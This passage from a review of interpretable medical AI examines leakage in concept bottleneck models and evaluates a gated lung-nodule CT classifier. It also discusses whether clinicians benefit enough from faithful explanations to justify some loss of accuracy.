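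Either failure can occur without the other. The layer in the first row got every concept right, but its trained last step still used extra information, scoring 0.56 on a leakage measure designed for that step. The correct rule cannot use extra information, so its leakage is zero by definition, but it misclassified 79% of the pictures when applied to the layer in the second row. Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" only for concept scores that match their names. Either failure means that a doctor who reads "malignant because the outline is spiky" gets an inaccurate account of what the model used.

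Researchers also replaced the concepts with random, meaningless ones. As the number of random concepts grew, final accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and real concepts did only marginally better than random ones. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a bottleneck's concepts are meaningful.

### The case for some leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing it would make many models useless, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the listed findings do not determine the diagnosis, a model restricted to them must lose accuracy unless the missing information reaches the prediction some other way.

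The main example uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A strict bottleneck, trained independently, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. The hybrid estimated the concepts about as well, with an average AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.939 for the strict model, and it responded better to corrections.

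Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must supply what the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept must be in the part of the model that a correction replaces. In the knee example, the second condition would have required a separate number for the joint space, so that confirming the spur would not change that number. To encourage this, training also penalizes wrong predictions made after all the concepts are set to their true values. Without the penalty, large hybrid models hardly responded to corrections.

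The paper also compares how the two bird models weight their inputs. On average, the hybrid and strict models shared 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species, while two strict models trained from different starting points shared 4.5. This overlap is weaker evidence that the models work alike than it looks, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unnamed numbers mattered a great deal. As with Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, showing only the largest terms could leave out most of the prediction.

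Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can ruin corrections in some designs, and that a user of a leaky model cannot fully reconstruct its reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model exploit misleading shortcuts and may make corrections fail on new kinds of data, but regards shortcuts as a general weakness of neural networks. There is no direct way to guarantee the second condition, so the paper relies on the hypothesis that training favours simple solutions, which would tend to satisfy it.

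A strict bottleneck with a readable second step explains its own predictions completely, even when its concept list is incomplete, though it cannot explain the part of the diagnosis that it gets wrong. This makes one of the paper's replies less convincing, namely that with an incomplete list even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The hybrid model classifies the birds more accurately, but its concepts give a less complete account of its calculation than the strict model's do.

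*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts leakage of information about the label if developers control it, since this can make up for missing concepts, but regards leakage between concepts as always undesirable. A doctor could more easily accept a number marked "other information from the image" than a bone spur score that partly measures the joint space.

### Penalizing leakage during training

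Moreau and colleagues tried to reduce leakage without losing accuracy. Their model, f-CBM, takes an image, text or both. It trains the two steps jointly but adds a penalty whenever a predicted concept carries more or less information about the label than the true concept does. The second step fits a separate curve to each concept and adds the results, as an additive model does, so the concepts do not have to compensate for a linear last step.

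The black-box baseline was the same underlying network, CLIP, trained without a bottleneck. Lower leakage scores are better:

| Task | Black-box accuracy | Independent bottleneck: accuracy / leakage | f-CBM: accuracy / leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, text only | 90.6% | 86.6% / 0.028 | 90.6% / 0.005 |
| News topics, text and photographs | 98.5% | 97.3% / 0.027 | 97.7% / 0.005 |
| Birds, smaller network | 91.3% | 66.2% / 0.032 | 79.3% / 0.026 |
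| Birds, larger network | 95.8% | 72.3% / 0.025 | 85.3% / 0.045 |

On news, f-CBM came within a percentage point of the black box with very little leakage. On birds, it was 12 points behind with the smaller network and 10.5 with the larger one. It beat the independent bottleneck by 13 points in both cases, but with the larger network it also leaked more, which contradicts the researchers' statement that it had by far the lowest leakage throughout. (The study also lists identical figures for the independent bottleneck on two different datasets, so the second row may contain a copying error.)

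On the news articles with photographs, adding the penalty reduced the leakage score from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy only from 98.2% to 98.0%. But a model trained to lower a score tends to do well on it, so the results for corrections are better evidence. On the same articles, f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as the researchers replaced its concepts with the true ones. Another model, with a leakage score of 0.377, got worse.

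This study used no medical data, and its "true" concepts came mostly from software that measured how similar each text or image was to a concept's name. If the software made consistent mistakes, f-CBM would have learned them, and neither the leakage score nor the corrections would have revealed them.

### A bypass around the findings

Developers of medical models face the same choice between a strict bottleneck and a leaky one. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues chose a hybrid in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (2026). Their network estimates eight radiological findings from a CT scan, but its final classifier also receives image features directly. They feared a strict bottleneck would lose accuracy if the findings were noisy or incomplete, and they warn that the findings do not fully explain every prediction.

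The hybrid's AUROC was 0.944 on held-out nodules from the collection it was trained on and 0.787 on nodules from another collection. The bypass may have let the model use clues specific to the first collection. But estimates of the findings can also get worse on unfamiliar scans, as the artificial pictures showed, so the drop alone does not establish that the bypass was the cause.

Two tests on the finished model would help. The first would replace the estimated findings with the radiologists' own, on both collections, to show how much of the drop came from misread findings. The second would give every patient the same average findings, to show how well the model predicts from the bypass alone. If the AUROC hardly changed in the second test, the model would be predicting mostly from the unnamed features, even if its listed findings were accurate. Parveen and Zia's network has no bypass, but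 information can still leak through its six findings, and measuring its accuracy alone would not detect that leakage.

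## One model tested in full: lung-nodule malignancy on CT

In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia ran nearly every kind of test covered so far on their lung-nodule network, a concept bottleneck model with six findings. The network also has a gate that excludes parts of the scan, and the researchers prove that, under one condition, the excluded parts cannot affect the prediction. They wrote pass criteria for 28 tests before running them. Sixteen tests passed, ten failed, and two gave mixed results.

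### The scans and the ratings

The scans come from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 CT cases. According to *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011), four radiologists read each scan alone and then again after seeing each other's marks, but did not have to agree. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as nodules of 3 mm or more, only 928 were marked that way by all four. The radiologists also rated each nodule's appearance and how suspicious it looked.

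Parveen and Zia started with the first 600 patients. After dropping nodules with borderline ratings and setting some aside for testing, they had 764 nodules from 348 patients, 33.2% of them labelled malignant. They divided the patients into five groups and trained five models, each tested on a different group and trained on the other four. They repeated this three times from different random starting points, for a total of 15 trained models.

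### A gate that closes patches

The network receives one slice through the middle of the nodule, divided into 64 patches. It calculates a number p between 0 and 1 for each patch, using only that patch's content, and converts it into a gate value:

gate = 1.2 × p − 0.1, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

The gate closes a patch, giving it a gate value of exactly 0, when its p is 1/12 or less. On held-out scans, it closed about two-thirds of the patches.

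The patches then pass through Mamba, a type of network that reads them in order and keeps a running summary. For each of six findings, the model takes a weighted average over the patches and turns it into an estimate between 0 and 1. The findings are spiculation, margin, sphericity, lobulation, subtlety (how hard the nodule is to spot) and texture. A logistic regression then combines the estimates.

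For a random half of the training patients, Parveen and Zia also penalized the gate for closing patches inside the radiologists' outline of the nodule. The gate was therefore trained with direct information about where nodules were, unlike the comparison models.

### What the guarantee covers

Closed patches still affect the result if they are left out only at the final average, because Mamba first mixes each patch with the three before it. Suppose a closed patch has a value of 5, the open patch after it has a value of 2, and mixing adds half of the earlier value to the later one. The open patch becomes 4.5. If the closed patch had been 9, the open patch would have become 6.5. Multiplying the closed patch by its gate value of 0 before mixing leaves the open patch at 2 in both cases.

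The proof applies the same reasoning to the whole network. The gate sets a closed patch to 0 before mixing, so the running summary contains nothing from it. A side branch can still carry some of the patch's content at its own position, but the final average gives that position a weight of 0. The six findings and the diagnosis therefore cannot depend on the closed patch.

Parveen and Zia checked this on all 15 trained models. They kept the gate values fixed, replaced the closed patches with air or extreme random noise, and switched off parts of the gate one at a time:

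| Where the gate acted | Largest change in a finding's log-odds | Largest change in the log-odds of malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Everywhere except Mamba's step size | 0 | 0 |
| Only before mixing and in the final average | 0 | 0 |
| Everywhere except before mixing | 5.44 | 5.02 |
| Nowhere | 6.69 | 5.40 |

A change of 5.02 in the log-odds would raise a 10% risk to 94%. Noise this extreme exaggerates the leakage a real scan would produce, but the zeros are exact and held for every model.

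The step size controls how much each patch rewrites the running summary, and some researchers have used it to map what a Mamba model relied on. Parveen and Zia began with that idea, but their results show that gating the step size is neither necessary nor sufficient to exclude a patch. Any network, not just Mamba, can have the guarantee if it sets excluded patches to zero early enough and leaves them out of the final average.

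The exact content of a closed patch makes no difference to the prediction as long as the gate values stay fixed. In practice, those values depend on the scan, so changing a closed patch may open it. When the researchers replaced the closed patches with air in an earlier version of the model and let the gate recalculate, all of them opened, and the findings' log-odds changed by 0.445 on average. A closed patch's content can therefore affect the prediction by determining whether the gate closes it.

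### How the baseline changes the apparent cost

The gated model's AUROC was 0.843, and the accuracy it seems to give up depends on which model it is compared with:

| Comparison model | AUROC | Gated model's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba with the six findings but no gate | 0.8428 | 0.0003 |
| Mamba without the findings | 0.8692 | 0.0267 |
| Vision transformer without the findings | 0.8760 | 0.0335 |
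| Convolutional network without the findings | 0.9079 | 0.0654 |

The first row shows how much accuracy is lost by adding the gate, and the second shows how much is lost by adding the gate and the bottleneck together. Both help in understanding the design, but a hospital choosing between this model and a black box would care more about the last row, because the hospital could use the convolutional network instead.

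How much the bottleneck reduced AUROC also depended on the underlying network. Adding the six findings lowered the convolutional network's AUROC by 0.0625, but the transformer's by only 0.0035, which was not statistically significant in any of the three repetitions. The transformer with findings reached 0.8725, making it the best interpretable model in the study. It was 0.035 behind the best black box, about half the gap for the gated model. Before the experiments, Parveen and Zia had predicted that the bottleneck would lower Mamba's AUROC by at most 0.02, and by less than it lowered the other networks'.

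The gate lowered the score very little, but only the gated model was trained with the radiologists' outlines. A gated version trained without them scored 0.804, which is 0.039 below the ungated Mamba bottleneck and 0.104 below the convolutional network. The researchers point out that a model without gates cannot use the outlines in the same way, because the penalty acts on the gate. But the comparison models could have learned to draw the outlines as a second task, which might have improved their scores too.

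Another missing baseline is a model that uses only the nodule's diameter. It might have come close to 0.843 here, because size alone performed as well as the bottleneck models of Tushar and colleagues, and radiologists tend to be more suspicious of large nodules.

### The gate as a ranking of patches

To test whether high gate values mark the most important patches, Parveen and Zia ran a deletion test that replaced patches with air and tracked how far the log-odds of malignancy moved. They divided the area under the curve by its maximum, so unlike the usual deletion score, a higher number is better. They also tested three post-hoc methods on the same models:

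| Ranking | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.655 |
| Gate | 0.905 |
| Gradient × input | 0.927 |
| MambaLRP | 0.927 |
| Hidden attention | 0.937 |

MambaLRP passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the patches. Hidden attention rewrites Mamba's calculation as attention weights. The gate beat the random ranking on all 15 models but never beat hidden attention. The researchers note that measuring changes in log-odds may favour gradient-based methods.

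The gate's large lead over a random ranking of all 64 patches is less impressive than it looks, because two-thirds of the patches are closed. Any ranking that puts the open ones first should do well, even if it orders them badly. Shuffling only the open patches would show whether the gate values contain any useful information beyond open or closed.

The post-hoc methods give closed patches a score of zero, so they are also consistent with the guarantee. Parveen and Zia suggest using the gate to show which patches the prediction could depend on, and a post-hoc method to rank those patches.

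Their results for other networks show that coding choices can easily change a method's score. On the convolutional bottleneck model, Grad-CAM at first scored below chance because the program broke ties by position and always explained the "malignant" class. After they fixed both problems, Grad-CAM scored 0.700, compared with 0.683 for a random ranking, and still failed their test.

### Retraining on centred and shifted scans

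Next, the researchers ran a retraining test like ROAR. They removed the 16 top-ranked patches from every image and trained a new Mamba classifier, so a lower AUROC is better for the ranking. They ran this test on scans centred on the nodule, and then on scans shifted by three patches so that the nodule was no longer in the middle:

| Patches removed | AUROC, centred scans | AUROC, shifted scans |
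|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Random | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Highest gate values | 0.721 | 0.666 |
| Highest hidden attention | 0.702 | 0.643 |
| Central square | 0.647 | 0.886 |

On centred scans, removing the gate's patches did less damage than removing the central square. This result reflects the cropping more than the gate, because the nodule was in the middle. On shifted scans, the central square contained only 10% of the nodule on average, while the gate's 16 patches contained 69%, and removing the gate's patches did far more damage than removing the square.

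Removing the central square of the shifted scans raised the AUROC by 0.034. Parveen and Zia think the square held mostly ordinary lung tissue, which gave the classifier irrelevant detail to learn, but they cannot rule out a side effect of the shift itself.

These results show that the gate selects patches with information about malignancy. As with ROAR, they do not show how the original model used those patches. The gate and hidden attention were statistically indistinguishable, which is unsurprising because they shared 81% of the patches removed from the shifted scans.

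### Gate maps from scrambled labels

Parveen and Zia then retrained the model after shuffling both the findings and the malignancy labels among the training nodules, but left the outlines correct. The retrained model predicted malignancy no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.480. Yet its gate maps had a rank correlation of 0.993 with those of the properly trained model, about the same as the 0.992 between two properly trained models with different starting points.

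The outlines are probably the reason. Both models learned from them where the nodule was, and the gate maps mostly show that location. In the earlier version trained without outlines, 8.6% of the map's weight fell inside the nodule, compared with 19.8% in the final model.

The model also has a separate gate for each finding, so in principle a doctor could compare the map for spiculation with the map for texture. But these maps were also as similar to the scrambled model's as to another properly trained model's. After the researchers subtracted what the six maps had in common, the remaining patterns had a correlation of only 0.078 between properly trained models. The correlation with the scrambled model was 0.034, so the labels may have had a slight influence. Patterns that change this much between training runs can't usefully explain a finding, and Parveen and Zia do not present them as explanations.

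The guarantee also held exactly for the scrambled model. Its gate map correctly showed which patches could affect its prediction, even though the prediction was worthless.

### Which inputs can matter, and why they do

Given the gate values, a doctor can be sure that the content of the closed patches did not affect the result. This guarantee does not show what the model found in the open patches, or why that made the nodule look malignant. The logistic regression shows exactly how the six estimates produce the diagnosis, but how the model gets those estimates from the open patches remains opaque.

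Researchers have studied the same problem in text for longer. Some language models first select a few words and then make a prediction from those words alone, so it is clear which words the second step received. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show that the selection itself can reveal the answer. For example, the first step could select words near the start of a positive review and near the end of a negative one. The second step would then need only the words' positions, while a reader would assume that it had used their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess the models' answers from the positions of the selected words. It was right up to 63% of the time on short film reviews, where chance is 50%, and up to 42% on news topics, where chance is 25%. The models may not have used the positions, but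 nothing in their design prevented it.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case, in which a model identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. One pixel cannot show which digit it belongs to, so the network that selected the pixel must have recognized the digit and encoded the answer in its choice.

They also describe a medical version in which the selected inputs are relevant but the decisive one is missing. Suppose a model predicts death in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is high, the selecting step sends the heart scan to the second step. If troponin is normal, it sends the chest X-ray instead. The troponin result determines which image is used, but the explanation omits it because the second step doesn't need it.

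Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, conclude that accepting a model's selection of words without knowing why it chose them is little different from accepting a black box's prediction. They replaced single words in film reviews with synonyms. In cases where the prediction stayed the same, the selected words still changed 34% of the time for one model and 23% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, close to guessing.

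The lung-nodule gate probably has not learned to encode the diagnosis in its choice of patches, since a gate trained on scrambled labels produced almost the same maps. But a map that follows the nodule also shows roughly how large it is, and the model could use the number and arrangement of open patches to estimate its size. A doctor would see highlighted tissue and assume that its texture or edge had mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg's check, which would test whether a simple classifier can predict the model's output from the 64 gate values alone, would work here too. If the classifier succeeded, the pattern of open patches would contain much of the answer.

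### How good the six findings are

The list of findings is the explanation a doctor would read most easily, but its estimates were not very accurate. Their average rank correlation with the radiologists' ratings was 0.404, where 1 would be perfect. The ungated Mamba model scored almost the same, 0.411, so the gate does not explain the low correlation. The convolutional and transformer bottlenecks reached about 0.51. Adding a second Mamba block raised the correlation to 0.469 and kept the guarantee, but doubled the number of parameters.

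These figures come from nodules outside the training data, which matters a great deal for this kind of measurement. One of Tushar and colleagues' models explained 98% of the variation in radiologists' ratings of its training nodules, but on other nodules it explained no more than 24% for any of the findings they highlight.

Parveen and Zia also replaced the estimated findings with the radiologists' ratings, one at a time in random order. The average AUROC rose to 0.893 after five corrections, then dipped to 0.890 after the sixth. The AUROC rose steadily in only seven of the 15 models. In one of the five patient groups, correcting every finding lowered the AUROC in all three repetitions, for example from 0.876 to 0.856.

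The researchers did not find the cause. They suggest that the estimates for that group may have carried extra information about malignancy, which the corrections removed, or that the group's ratings were unusual. Sequential training could also contribute, since it fits the regression to the model's estimates instead of the radiologists' ratings. Refitting the regression on the ratings and repeating the corrections would test whether sequential training contributes.

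In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026), correcting the wrong findings of another bottleneck model trained on LIDC-IDRI raised its AUROC much more, from 0.764 to 0.903. However, that model had learned from findings for only 10% of its training patients, which left more errors to correct. One of its seven findings was also whether the nodule measured 10 mm or more, so some corrections supplied the true size category.

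Even with corrected findings, Parveen and Zia's model stayed below the convolutional network's 0.908, so misread findings explain only part of the gap. The rest may come from information the six findings leave out, or from the regression being too simple. Both studies probably overstate what corrections would achieve in a clinic, because the same panel of radiologists supplied both the findings and the malignancy ratings. A radiologist who suspects cancer may rate the nodule's outline as spikier as a result.

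To look for leakage between findings, Parveen and Zia trained small networks to predict each finding from the features the model uses for a different one. Some success is expected because, for example, spiky nodules also tend to be lobulated. Predicting one finding from the radiologists' true rating of another gave an average AUROC of 0.680. Using the model's features instead raised this by only 0.005 (95% interval −0.012 to 0.021), so there was no sign of extra leakage. They had hoped for a difference clearly below zero, which an earlier version had achieved, and counted this as a failure.

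They also found a problem with the oracle impurity score, a standard measure of leakage. More than half of the squared score reflected how poorly features predicted their own finding, which is a matter of accuracy, not leakage. Neither measure tests whether the six estimates contain extra information about malignancy. A concepts-task leakage score would, and might also help explain the odd results of the corrections.

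### What another set of patients could change

None of these results come from an untouched test set. Parveen and Zia set aside 183 nodules, but they checked the results on them three times during development and then changed the model, so they left those nodules out of every reported figure. They also chose some settings using nodules that remain in the main dataset, so the reported accuracies are probably slightly too high for all the models. The retraining and scrambling experiments each used only one random starting point.

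The model also has not been tested at another hospital, where the scores of Tushar and colleagues' models fell from 0.86 to about 0.73. The guarantee would still hold there because it follows from the structure of the network, but the accuracy and the gate's ability to find the nodule might decline.

Using a single slice is another limitation, since findings such as sphericity describe a nodule in three dimensions. The researchers tried a three-dimensional version once, reusing the settings from the two-dimensional one. On one validation set, the ungated model's AUROC was 0.719 in three dimensions, compared with 0.899 in two. They attribute the lower score to limited computing and tuning.

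Parveen and Zia propose testing the model on the remaining LIDC-IDRI patients or on an independent group. Testing on the remaining patients would give a cleaner estimate of how well the model predicts radiologists' suspicion, but would not measure how well it detects cancer. Its accuracy on the two tasks could differ greatly. In the contest run by Peeters and colleagues, radiologists' risk ratings had an average AUROC of 0.70 for cancer in nodules of 5 to 15 mm, so a model that copied such ratings perfectly would do no better on those nodules.

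## Whether a faithful explanation is worth a loss of accuracy

Parveen and Zia's lung-nodule network has an AUROC about 0.065 below that of the best black box in their study, but it gives doctors an exact guarantee about which parts of the scan could have affected a prediction. Philosophers and medical researchers disagree about whether a hospital should accept this kind of trade-off. Some of the dispute is about values, but much of it is about what doctors do with explanations.

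### The case for letting accuracy decide

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that validated accuracy should take priority over explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Medical theories have also often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, believing this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

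A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so London wants concrete assurance that patients gain something in return. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models without that assurance "simply a lethal prejudice". In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote this charge to answer it. They acknowledge one piece of evidence for it, a citizens' jury study in which people were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other fields.

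*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) explains that London wants developers to test models as drugs are tested, preferably in randomised trials that measure patients' health, and does not ask hospitals to trust a high AUROC. Unlike most people, London thinks the model in the pneumonia case was right that asthma patients who receive the usual care have a low risk. The mistake, on this view, would have been to use the model for a decision nobody had validated it for.

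That is correct, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have noticed the mistake in time. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have shown it, because those hospitals also sent people with asthma to intensive care. A trial of sending home patients rated low-risk could have shown it only by harming some of them. The team in the 1990s found the problem beforehand by reading a rule.

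In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but doubt that they can support a decision about one patient. A doctor looking at a single heatmap often cannot tell whether it makes sense and falls back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend validating models rigorously, both within and outside the hospitals that supplied the data, and caution against requiring explanations.

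Their premise is about the quality of current explanations, so their argument is much weaker against a scorecard, where the points are the calculation itself. London's argument applies even to a perfectly faithful explanation, because it is about what the patient gains from having one.

### The case for accepting a small loss

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a prediction helps patients only if a doctor acts on it. Experts often reject advice from software that would have improved their decisions, which is called algorithm aversion. It is more common when they have seen the software make a mistake or find it opaque. If doctors ignore an accurate black box but use a slightly less accurate model that they understand, patients may do better with the less accurate model.

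Doctors also want different things from a model. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted the most accurate answer possible, while others wanted only to be shown suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For the second group, knowing why the software picked an area could matter more than its error rate.

The argument about aversion does not show that explanations need to be faithful, because a convincing but unfaithful explanation could reassure a reluctant doctor just as well. If the aim is only to get doctors to use the software, plausibility is enough. Hatherley and colleagues do not recommend relying on plausibility alone. They regard post-hoc explanations as approximate and incomplete, and add that an account of why a model reached a judgment is different from a reason to think the judgment is good.

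A better reason to want faithfulness is that it helps doctors catch errors. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, describe a doctor who sees from a model's explanation that it treated a laboratory result the doctor finds worrying as harmless. The doctor can then discount the prediction for that patient and report the problem. This works only if the explanation is faithful. If the model actually gave the result a lot of weight, the doctor would be rejecting a sound prediction.

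Cinà and colleagues think the objection about single patients applies mainly to images, because a highlighted patch lacks the clear meaning of an input such as "glucose" on a patient record. They also reject the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. Trials are also slow and expensive, so an explanation that reveals early on that a model is implausible can save the cost of a trial.

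They want developers to decide case by case whether an explanation justifies a loss of accuracy. A tool that speeds up image reconstruction may need no explanation, while a tool that predicts complications may need one if doctors are supposed to judge its reasons.

Fairness could justify a loss of accuracy even if health outcomes do not improve. In an article that is generally sceptical of explainable AI, quoted by the journalist Pearson, Boris Babic and co-authors write that where a fair procedure matters, "we may prefer to trade off some accuracy". In triage, for example, a patient who loses the last intensive-care bed to someone else may be owed a decision based on medically relevant facts, even if an opaque model would have saved slightly more lives overall. People who care only about total lives saved will reject this argument, and a reader study could not settle the disagreement.

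### Grote's doubts about simple models

Rudin avoids the dilemma by arguing that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy. The accuracy gaps measured on patient records are mostly small, which supports her. Grote doubts that her view extends to images, because the software that first matched medical experts at image-based diagnosis used deep networks. Where such a network performs extremely well, a regression or a decision tree is unlikely to match it.

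Grote nevertheless defends another kind of interpretable model, hybrids that combine a deep network with readable parts. One main example is BagNet, which Grote describes as close to the best networks in accuracy, although Hesse and colleagues measured a sizeable gap. The other is the mammogram prototype network by Barnett and colleagues. Its AUROC for malignancy was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists, and Grote notes that nobody had established how it compared with an unconstrained network on that task.

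Grote argues that London's comparison with drugs also fails, because the results of drug trials carry over to new hospitals better than those of software trials. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable. If a hospital has to choose, Grote would rather it use a model whose workings are reasonably well understood and stable than one that performs brilliantly under some conditions and fails badly under others.

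That preference assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the readable model is the stable one. The concept models built by Tushar and colleagues did much worse on nodules from another hospital, even though anyone could read how the models combined their findings. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. It helps by giving developers a better chance of finding out why performance dropped.

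### How many errors doctors would have to catch

An invented example shows what an explanation has to achieve. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. A black box has a sensitivity of 90%, which means it flags 90 of the 100 patients with cancer and misses 10. An interpretable model has a sensitivity of 87% and misses 13. Both wrongly flag 90 of the 900 healthy patients.

The interpretable model misses 13 cancers, three more than the black box. If doctors never correct the black box, doctors using the interpretable model need to catch three of its 13 misses, or 23%, to do as well. But doctors using a black box still look at the patient, and they will catch some of its mistakes without an explanation. If they catch two of its 10 misses, eight remain, and doctors using the interpretable model have to catch five of 13 to match them.

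| Sensitivity of the interpretable model | Cancers it misses | Share doctors must catch if they catch none of the black box's misses | Share doctors must catch if they catch 2 of the black box's 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 11 | 9% | 27% |
| 87% | 13 | 23% | 38% |
| 85% | 15 | 33% | 47% |
| 80% | 20 | 50% | 60% |

Let s be a model's sensitivity and c the share of its misses that doctors catch. The two models leave the same number of missed cancers when:

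(1 − s of interpretable model) × (1 − c with explanation) = (1 − s of black box) × (1 − c without explanation)

The number of patients with cancer cancels out of this equation, so the required share is the same for a rare disease, although fewer extra cancers are missed. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had cancer, the same fall in sensitivity would mean 0.3 extra misses instead of three. For a given fall, the required share also rises with the black box's sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 98% to 95%, the interpretable model would again miss three more cancers per 100, but only five in total. If doctors never corrected the black box, they would have to catch three of those five to make up the difference.

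Explanations can also lead doctors to dismiss correct alarms. If doctors dismiss two of the interpretable model's 87 correct alarms, they have to catch seven of its 13 misses, or 54%, to bring the number of missed cancers down to eight, the same as with the black box. They have to find those seven among the 823 patients the model has cleared. If they wrongly overrule the model for 2% of the 810 healthy people in that group, they create 16 more false alarms.

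The argument about aversion depends on how often doctors would adopt the black box's answers. Suppose doctors working alone would find 80 of the 100 cancers, and that for each patient they either adopt the model's answer or keep their own. If they always adopt the interpretable model's answer, they find 87. If they adopt the black box's answer for a share u of patients, chosen without regard to who has cancer, they find 80 + 10u. They therefore find more cancers with the black box if they adopt its answer for more than 70% of patients.

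### Correct explanations of wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) tested whether explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the software suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was present. The suggestion came with no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both, with 20 X-rays in each condition.

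The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was on a seven-point scale. An explanation could score well even when the advice was wrong, for instance by describing something that was in the image but did not support the suggested diagnosis.

Averaged over all the cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, because gains in some cases cancelled losses in others:

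- When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap.
- When the advice was wrong but the explanation was relatively correct, text made participants about 10% more likely to agree with the software than no explanation did.
- When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, text and a heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. (The paper also gives this gain as 4.3 points.)
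- When the two did not match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

Participants still liked the text best. They judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate by design.

Kayser and colleagues state that clinical correctness is different from faithfulness, so their study does not show what faithful explanations do. It does suggest that they may not help doctors catch a model that misjudged the right evidence. For example, a model might detect a white patch in the lung and call it bleeding when the cause is pneumonia. The explanation "there is a white patch here" would be both correct and faithful, and a doctor who checked the image would find the patch and might be reassured. Faithfulness does help doctors catch a model that used the wrong evidence. If the model had relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the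 image, a faithful explanation would have exposed the error.

The size of the gain matters too. In the invented example, doctors had to catch 27% of misses instead of 20% to offset a one-point fall in sensitivity. That seven-point rise is roughly the improvement Kayser and colleagues found in the favourable cases. Offsetting a three-point fall required a rise of 18 points, well beyond anything in their results. Their measure differs because it covers right and wrong advice together, but the comparison suggests that explanations like these could make up for only a very small loss of accuracy.

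Participants also took longer with text explanations, spending 42.8 seconds on an X-ray compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation. For the 823 cleared patients in the example, this would add about an hour and a half of reading.

Written explanations need particular care because they persuade people and are often unfaithful. In their deletion tests, Bolla and colleagues found that removing a symptom a language model had cited changed its answer only 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for anatomical findings. They advise doctors to treat such explanations as hypotheses about the model's reasoning.

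### Sonographers with and without explanations

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied an interpretable model directly in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They normally do this by measuring the head, so judging by eye was new to them. Each assessed 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its explanation.

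The model was a prototype network adapted from ProtoPNet. The researchers pruned it so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%. A display of only four prototypes therefore leaves out less of the calculation.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 23.5 days |
| Participants with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Participants with the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
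| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The estimate helped a great deal, and the explanation improved results further, but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers compared the last two stages as if different people had taken part in each. The published changes make it possible to pair each participant's results instead, which gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Some of that improvement could also come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations last.

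Six participants improved and four got worse, two of those four by more than four days. One of the two said the explanations had made them lose interest in the model, so they stopped looking at its estimates. The other had found the explanations interesting. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved.

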